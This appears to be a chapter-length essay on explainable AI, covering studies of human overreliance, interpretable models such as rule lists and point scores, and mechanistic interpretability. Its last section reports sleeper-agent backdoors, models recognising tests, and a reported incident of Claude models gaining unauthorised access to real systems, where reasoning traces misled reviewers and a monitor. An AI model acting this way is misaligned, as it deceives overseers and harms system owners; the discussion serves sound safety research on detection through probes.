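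Even an inaccurate tool is useful if people can easily tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels pictures correctly only 10% of the time, helping a person who is right 80% of the time. If she can always recognise the AI's correct labels, she accepts those and labels the other 90% of the pictures herself, for an expected accuracy of 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

The same type of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, a reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

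Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on lending, they did not. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the experiments' results when they classified the explanations, and deciding whether an explanation allows verification leaves room for judgement.

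### A checkable explanation need not be faithful

The AI could have guessed its answer, and a separate program could have searched for a path afterwards. Premise E1 would be false, but a person following the line would catch a bad path just as easily. Likewise, a language model may answer from memory and look for a source later, but a reader who finds the answer in a reliable source still has good grounds for accepting it. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. They grant that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a tool can do.

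So E2 can hold where E1 fails. A path is also a more reliable aid than Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation marks, which helped only as long as they happened to track the system's errors. Anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. If the AI gets worse, more of its paths will cross walls, and people who check will reject more of its answers. Their trust is therefore warranted, even though they know nothing about how the AI works.

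Even in a maze, checking a proposed path has limits. If the path crosses a wall, it is wrong, but another path may exist. A valid path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by varying how hard it was to check the AI's suggestions. Across five studies, 731 online participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, usually with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which cut through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

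On small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. Searching a maze that size takes far longer than following a line. When people got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which were hard to check, they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.

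People also checked more when correct answers earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. This may be because checking gains so little when the bonus is small. Someone who accepts every suggestion is right 80% of the time, so checking can add at most 20% of the bonus per maze on average, which is 0.2 cents with the smaller bonus and 10 cents with the larger. If the AI were right 98% of the time, checking would add at most 1 cent even with the larger bonus. On this reasoning, explanations have to become easier to check as tools improve, or people will stop checking them. The loan officer may also have little incentive to check, since it is the bank that loses money on a default and the applicant who bears the consequences of a refusal.

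In a small exploratory study, the line marking a suggested route through a maze turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can detect a wall crossing could withhold the suggestion. It is harder to design explanations that help people catch errors the software can't detect, and we can learn little about that from a maze in which every mistake is visible.

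### Answers that nobody can check yet

Many tools make predictions about people that no one can verify at the time. Suppose ten loan applicants submit identical forms, and eight of them will repay. A tool that approves all ten is right about eight, and no explanation based on the form could help a loan officer identify the other two.

Fok and Weld use a similar pair of loan applications to criticise the usual definition of overreliance. Under that definition, the officer overrelies on the tool when she accepts its advice on one applicant but not when she accepts it on the other, though she had no way to tell the two cases apart. They would rather judge her strategy, by asking whether she follows the tool when it is more likely to be right than she is. The wrong approvals still cost the bank money, so they are worth counting, but better explanations can't eliminate them.

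An explanation of a prediction can expose an obvious flaw, as when a tool diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because tools often go wrong for reasons that look sensible and can also be right for bad reasons. A doctor who rejects an answer because the reason is bad may therefore be rejecting a correct diagnosis.

### Making people think before they accept

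If people skip checks they could make, a designer can change the procedure instead of the explanation. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think, like doctors' checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these steps with an AI that gave advice on photographs of meals. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

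The 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using any of the three forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice from 8% to 27%, still far below the 49% who found it on the same meals with no AI.

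Accuracy over all the meals barely changed (56% without forcing, 57% with it), because people also rejected more good advice. The AI was right about three meals in four, so a small drop in accepting good advice almost cancelled the gain from rejecting bad advice. The averages imply that people accepted correct suggestions about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. By that rough calculation, discernment rose from 8 to 19 points.

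Users rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. They also trusted these designs less and were less keen to use them, though those two differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the result is not specific to having users commit to an answer first.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, separately tested the effect of having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In their experiment, 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. People who had to answer first accepted significantly more of the wrong advice than people who saw the advice immediately, whether or not it came with an explanation. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put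 effort into a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion.

The conflict may be explained by whether people could check the answer themselves. Someone who has studied a photograph can see the rice that the AI missed, but someone who has studied a student's grades has only a guess, which she has reason to doubt when the AI disagrees. If this explanation is right, committing to an answer first helps when people can check it and may hurt when they can't. Neither experiment tested this directly.

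Getting people more involved is not enough by itself to make them more accurate. In a small experiment on meal planning for diabetes, reported in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), some participants entered their own confidence in their answers. These participants engaged more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Explanations that adapt to the user's trust

Forcing designs treat every user alike, including those who already doubt the tool too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants rated their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

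Srinivasan and Thomason then made the explanation depend on the latest rating. The AI added reasons why its answer was right when the rating was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when the rating was above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of wrong advice that people adopted to the share of correct advice that people refused.

The adaptive explanations reduced this measure by up to 38% in an experiment that gave supporting reasons when trust was low, and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20% in another that gave opposing reasons when trust was high. Both figures cover only cases where trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The smallest improvements in the same experiments were 9% and 8%. Showing an explanation every time generally worked less well, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

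Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but the result was in the same direction in a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy on the science questions was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without.

A bank would struggle to copy this procedure, because participants learned the right answer after every problem and then reported their trust, whereas a loan officer gets no such quick feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but their estimates were too inaccurate to reliably identify when trust was low or high.

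The design also responds to how much a user trusts the tool, whether or not that trust is warranted. An officer who trusts an excellent tool would keep receiving reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may not be a problem when an AI is much more accurate than its user, and suggest comparing trust with the tool's reliability.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

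Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI tools should stop making recommendations for many important decisions. Miller compares current tools to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then defends it. Miller thinks this makes people fixate on one option. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", is like a friend called Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it.

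Miller sketches a tool for skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor explore each. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor then makes the diagnosis. Miller intends this design for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, since it takes more mental effort than reading a recommendation. Miller also admits that people might ignore the evidence, as they have ignored explanations.

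Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal on house prices. Their software calculates a weight of evidence for each fact about a house:

weight = log [ *P*(fact | option) / *P*(fact | any other option) ]

Suppose 30% of people who default on a loan have been in their job for less than a year, compared with 10% of people who repay. A short job tenure then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

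The 302 participants judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. Two of the three groups could not see the model's prediction, so the table shows how often people's own choices matched it.

| What participants saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with evidence about that price | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8 |
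| Evidence about the predicted price only | 58.8% | 54.2% | 5 |
| Evidence about all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22 |

People who saw the evidence about all three prices gave the model's wrong answers far less often than people who saw a recommendation, and its right answers only somewhat less often. They also did slightly better on a score that combines accuracy with confidence, and took no longer. This is a better result for E2 than most, on a task where people couldn't verify the answer. Comments from a second group of participants suggest one reason is that people realised the model was uncertain when the evidence for two prices was about equally strong.

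A plain confidence figure might have given participants the same information, but Le and colleagues did not include a group that saw one. Bansal's explanations showed no benefit over such a figure. Evidence can also mislead. For one house that had sold for a high price, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant who saw that evidence chose medium. Palod's two-sided explanations had a similar weakness.

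### Explanations for the person affected

An explanation can also help people who never use the tool and so don't have to decide whether to rely on it. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and how to challenge it, so she needs a faithful explanation. If her postcode caused the refusal but the bank sends her a sound argument about her debts, she will dispute the wrong thing. A counterfactual explanation would at least be true of the model.

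Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to such an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to describe the model's internal computation. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

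The date when Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. The Act originally set it as 2 August 2026, but the EU then amended the timetable. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system in Section 1, so an applicant may be unable to enforce the right before December 2027.

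Letting loan applicants contest decisions brings in a second person to look for errors. This corrects only wrong refusals, because people the bank wrongly approves have no reason to complain. But those refusals are the errors missing from the bank's own records of defaults.

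## Models built to be interpretable

If a whole model fitted in a refusal letter, the letter could give an applicant the true reasons for the decision without LIME, SHAP or a written rationale. Suppose a bank awards 3 points for more than two years in the same job, 2 points for debts below a third of income and 1 point for owning a home, and lends to anyone with at least 4 points. A refused applicant can add up her points, spot any mistake in the bank's sum, and see what would have got her the loan. The points are both the computation and the explanation, so premise E1, that the explanation reports what drove the output, is true by construction.

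### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models like this whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life. The alternative is a black box, a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. The core of the argument is short:

- (R1) If a post-hoc explanation always matched the model, it could replace the model.
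- (R2) If it doesn't always match, it is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when.
- (R3) For many high-stakes decisions, a readable model is as accurate as a black box.
- (R4) So organisations should use the readable model and drop the explanation.

Afroogh and colleagues use R1 to argue against simplified stand-in models. As noted above, R1 is limited because a partial account can be accurate as far as it goes. But Rudin adds that an explanation can agree with a model on nearly every case and still misdescribe how the model reaches its predictions. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in American data, so a stand-in that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model doesn't use race.

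Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. That conclusion doesn't follow, but COMPAS may still use race, and outsiders can't check because its formula is a trade secret.

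To illustrate R2, Rudin describes an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, and concludes that nobody can trust the explanation or the model. This seems too strong for the loan officer, who already gets useful advice from a tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases. The argument works better for the refused applicant. She receives one explanation, needs it to be true of her own case, and can't tell whether hers is among the 10% of cases where the explanation disagrees with the model.

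Complicated models are also more prone to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With three inputs, about 3% would. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge could see the omission in a readable formula and allow for it.

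The argument depends mostly on R3. If black boxes were much more accurate, R1 and R2 would show only that their accuracy comes with drawbacks.

### Rules, trees, curves and concepts

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. Rudin's main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
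2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS's other inputs therefore don't seem to improve its predictions, though matching COMPAS doesn't make the list good enough to decide who gets bail.

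Any reader can also see that the list predicts arrest for a woman of 22 with two prior offences but not for a woman of 19 with three. A defence lawyer could challenge this oddity in court, but couldn't look for a similar flaw in COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS produced the list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 10 more cases in every 1,000 to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can skip most of them by proving that they can't be the best. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

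A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Older software chooses the questions one at a time and never goes back to change a bad one. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare a tree from a 1984 method with one from a newer method that searches over whole trees. On a standard test problem, the old tree had 16 endpoints and was right on 69.4% of new cases, while the new one had 9 and was right on 73.2%. Poor search may therefore explain some of the accuracy that simple models appear to lose.

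In an additive model, each input has its own curve, and the model adds up the values:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + *f*₃(job tenure)

A reader can see from the curve for debt, for example, that it is flat up to a third of income and then drops. The designer can also add a term for a pair of inputs. In the earlier SHAP example, income and postcode had an interaction worth 0.20, which the bar chart divided between them without labelling it. In an additive model, that interaction would have its own term. A point score is the simplest additive model, with whole-number steps instead of curves.

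A concept bottleneck is a two-stage neural network that brings some of this readability to images and text. The first stage scores the raw input on named concepts, and the second computes the answer from those scores alone. For a loan application letter, the concepts might be "steady work" and "other debts". A loan officer who sees that the score for "steady work" is wrong can correct it and run the second stage again.

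But only the second stage is readable. The first is an ordinary network, and training may lead it to encode other information in the exact value of a score. For example, a score of 0.71 for "steady work" instead of 0.70 could partly reflect the applicant's postcode.

### A seizure score, from input to risk

Many seizures in seriously ill patients have no visible signs, so hospitals look for them with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, and the 2HELPS2B score helps doctors decide who needs it. A machine-learning program called RiskSLIM derived the score from 5,427 recordings.

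| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern on one side of the brain, or repeating patterns on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be very short seizures | 2 |

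Take a patient who had a suspected seizure yesterday (1 point). Her EEG shows discharges repeating on the left side (1 point) at 2.5 per second (1 point), so her score is 3. The published risks match a simple formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

For a score of 3, the exponent is zero and the risk is 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, about 2.7, so a fourth point would raise her risk to 73%.

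Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, checked these predictions on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had seizures | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The score's estimates are slightly low from 1 point upwards, but the typical error was only 4 percentage points. Struck and colleagues recommend calculating the score from the first hour of recording. A patient with a score of 0 needs no further monitoring, one with a score of 1 needs 12 hours, and anyone with a higher score needs at least 24.

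The score also worked on shorter recordings in a different setting. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to routine EEGs, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long, at one hospital in Taiwan in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. Seizures followed within a day in 12% of cases with a score of 1 and in all cases with a score of 4 or more, though only five cases scored that high.

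These results show that the score is useful, but a black box trained on the full recordings might still do better. A neurologist also still has to do the hardest part, finding the patterns in the EEG, before anyone can add up points.

### Why simple models often keep up

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

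error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε

Rudin argues that if the set of models almost as accurate as the best one is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. For example, suppose the most accurate loan model multiplies the debt ratio by 5.37, and any multiplier from 4.6 to 6.2 is almost as good. A designer who wants a whole number can then use 5 or 6. If only multipliers from 5.30 to 5.45 were almost as good, no whole number would work. Readable models are scattered among all possible models much as whole numbers are among decimals, so a wider set is more likely to contain one.

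The set of models that predict about equally well tends to be large when the outcome depends on things the data don't contain. For example, whether a borrower repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that happen after she applies, so no model can predict repayment very precisely, and many models are about equally accurate.

This makes a simple accurate model likely but not certain, and finding one can be hard. Rudin and colleagues describe a model with two large weights, 5.3 and 6.1, and many small ones of around 0.3. Rounding to whole numbers turns the small weights into zeros, although together they may matter a lot. Programs such as RiskSLIM therefore search for good whole-number weights directly.

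When a Rashomon set (the set of models with about the same accuracy) is large, an applicant's result can depend on which model is chosen. Two models that are each right on 800 of 1,000 applications can disagree on as many as 400. Rudin welcomes this variety because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But an applicant who was refused because of that choice can't learn this from even a perfectly faithful explanation of the chosen model.

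### How far the accuracy premise holds

R3 is most plausible for tabular data, where each column, such as income or age, means something by itself. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO provided a direct test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes were no more accurate than readable models on FICO's data, and that an additive model won one of the prizes.

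Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, which helped them find and correct errors in the data.

One reason for caution is that the most striking examples come from Rudin, the main advocate of the approach, who co-wrote the prize-winning FICO model and helped to develop CORELS. The comparisons also date from 2021 or earlier, and methods for tabular data have improved since. Even a small gap in accuracy can matter to a large lender. If a bank decides 100,000 applications a year, a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more wrong decisions.

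R3 also depends on what counts as readable. Rudin and colleagues see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. An additive model with forty curves may match a black box's accuracy, and an auditor could study it in a week, but a loan officer couldn't use it to think through a case. The evidence for equal accuracy is therefore weaker for very small models, which would help her most.

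Neural networks have a clear advantage on images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin proposes making the networks themselves more readable. One design identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It is roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. A viewer can see which comparisons decided the answer, but not how the earlier layers computed the similarity between two heads. R3 therefore holds for images only if partial readability is enough.

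Rudin suggests that regulators could require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Testing R3 for each use in this way would be more informative than a general verdict. Companies may resist, because it is hard to charge for a model small enough to fit on an index card. They also argue that applicants could game an open model. Rudin replies that a good credit score should rise only when people become better borrowers.

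### What people do with a transparent model

Even if all of Rudin's premises hold, a readable model may not improve its users' decisions. Whether it does depends on premise E2, that reading an explanation improves discernment. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this premise in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

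All participants saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. The model used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its result. The two-fact formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

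In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely, even though the model's estimates were more accurate than participants' own on ordinary apartments.

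The last two apartments were a test of whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, as much as another 700 square feet. People who saw the formula corrected for this less than people who saw a black box. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and a known sale price. Participants with no model estimated that price most accurately, and those who saw a formula did worst.

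A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew a model existed. The formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistakes, but it still didn't lead them to follow good predictions more closely.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, explains the pattern best. Half of them saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with numbers, so they paid less attention to the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with all eight facts did worst at guessing the model's predictions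 and estimating ordinary prices.

These results weaken the example of the judge who reads a formula and allows for what it leaves out. Participants with the two-fact formula could see that it ignored bedrooms, but they still didn't allow for the omission. The result may not carry over to judges, because the participants were laypeople using a simple sum, while a judge has training and a grave charge is harder to overlook than a third bathroom. Still, anyone who expects officials to correct for what a transparent model leaves out now needs evidence that they do. The results don't contradict Rudin and colleagues, who write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and they don't affect R1, R2 or R3, which are about models.

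The same experiments also provide a good argument for transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its formula and noticed that it added value for bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. They point out that this analysis would have been harder with a black box. A bank's analyst could study a loan model in the same way before it goes into use, and program a warning for the cases it handles badly. The loan officer would then benefit from the analyst's reading of the formula without having to read it herself, and the bank might do best to hide it until she asks for it.

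For an analyst, a short, readable model also meets the first two premises of the argument for internal evidence. The formula is what the model computes (M1), and there is no further computation that could contain a harmful process (M2).

### Readable language models

A point score can't write a letter or answer an arbitrary question, so a readable language model has to be a neural network of some kind. One option is to extend the concept bottleneck so that the model chooses each word using scores for named concepts. A user could see which concepts made a word more likely and switch one off. How much capability the model loses depends on the list of concepts, because it can't use a distinction that no concept captures, and predicting text well takes an enormous number of distinctions. A designer can add an unnamed channel to carry the remaining distinctions. This recovers capability, but a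 harmful process could then run through that channel, and M2 would fail.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the standard network design for language models, on Python code. To simplify the connections between neurons, they set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

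The researchers then looked for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. For each of 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers deleted only the circuit, which showed that the network depended on it.

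One of these circuits, with 12 parts and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the right mark, single or double. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the place where the model must close the quotation.

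Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checks whether the result is high enough. As with the bathrooms, reading the computation helped people work out where to look for an error. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 fragments of text but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

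But the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand were among the simplest, and each took about a day to interpret. They acknowledge that circuits for harder tasks still contain parts with several unrelated roles. A few readable circuits therefore support M1 much better than M2. A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines weights one at a time instead of task by task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is closer to a full inventory, though the unexplained weights could still matter.

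Sparse language models currently fail R3 by a wide margin. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

They also propose using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A test on another task had a weaker effect.

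Used this way, the sparse model stands in for another model, so R2 applies again, and the readable account will be wrong wherever the two models differ. But the comparison covers the activations at every layer as well as the outputs, which makes it a stricter test than the one ProPublica's formula passed. This use also makes the method similar to the rest of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify as post-hoc because it usually starts from an already trained network.

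## Evidence about a model's internal computation

Developers did not design the language models in common use to be readable, and sparse replacements are far from matching them. Researchers who want mechanistic evidence about these models have to study a finished network with billions of weights, which is slow and expensive. They think the work is worthwhile because some questions about a model seem impossible to answer with tests or explanations.

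### Why alignment researchers look inside

Two models that give the same answers in every test can still compute them differently, like the loan models with and without the postcode pattern, and then give different answers in new situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, makes the same point about neural networks in general, and adds that tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

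A model may also behave differently in situations it identifies as tests. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents" in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 behavior, probably because the model already behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, so there were no errors to correct. Tests that used only 2023 dates would not have revealed the problem.

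The researchers planted that trigger, but current models recognise tests without one. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better at this than earlier models, which made it hard to tell whether the model was aligned or only acted that way when it guessed it was being tested.

Asking the model doesn't resolve the doubt, because its explanation is another output. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic noted that reading a model's reasoning trace, or asking it follow-up questions, works only if the model knows why it acted and reports this honestly. It had learned this from its own mistake in July, when it relied on the traces to report that Claude appeared to attack real targets because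 it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew the claim and regretted having treated Claude's statements about its beliefs as evidence of what it believed. In a later test, an automated monitor that read the traces made the same error and judged the most serious attack harmless.

So the evidence has to come from something other than the model's answers about itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) argues for reading a model's activations instead of questioning it, because a strategically deceptive model might answer falsely, and because a model might work out its answer from the whole conversation so far when the researchers want to know what it represented at an earlier moment.

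This argument is much weaker for a bounded tool. A loan model that reads a form and returns a score has no other way to act. If the bank tests it on real past applications, nothing on the forms distinguishes the test from ordinary use, so the model has no cue to behave differently. The bank can also check the scores against who later repays. Barez and colleagues come close to this objection when they describe internal analysis as a resource-intensive complement to lighter methods, needed mainly for detecting hidden intentions, proving that a capability is absent, or providing guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs.

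The objection answers the worry about test awareness, but a bounded tool can still rely on a shortcut, such as a postcode pattern, that fails when the applicants change. Many tools are also less bounded than they look. If the bank uses a general language model with instructions to assess loans, those instructions limit the model's task but not what it can compute, so it may well recognise an invented applicant as a test. This is another reason why genuine applications are the better test.

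### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is the simplest way to read activations. Researchers collect activations from inputs with a known property, such as letters from salaried and self-employed applicants, and fit one weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the groups. With activations *h*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the probe's estimate is

*P*(self-employed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

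A probe on two activations might have weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. For a letter that produces activations of 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the estimate is 98%. For activations of 1 and 2, the sum is −1 and the estimate is 27%.

Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues report that researchers trained probes on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger is present. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probes scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. Safety training had failed to remove the behaviour, but the probes could detect when it was about to occur using a simple weighted sum of the model's activations.

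A probe can test only for a property that someone has thought of in advance and collected labelled examples of. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. A loan model may represent the applicant's postcode just because it appears on the application form, without using it in the decision.

Researchers who don't know what to look for might try reading the neurons one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for more meaningful units. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them:

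*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … , with most of the *f* values at zero

Each *d* is a pattern and each *f* is its strength. Suppose that in a model with two neurons, "high debt" is the pattern (1, 1), "long job tenure" is (1, −1) and "self-employed" is (1, 0). The first neuron is active for all three, so its value alone doesn't show which features are present. An activation of (3, 3) is clearly debt at strength 3, but (2, 0) could be "self-employed" at strength 2, or debt and tenure at strength 1 each. The autoencoder tends to use fewer features, so it outputs "self-employed". This is usually sensible, but it is wrong for an indebted applicant who has held the same job for a long time.

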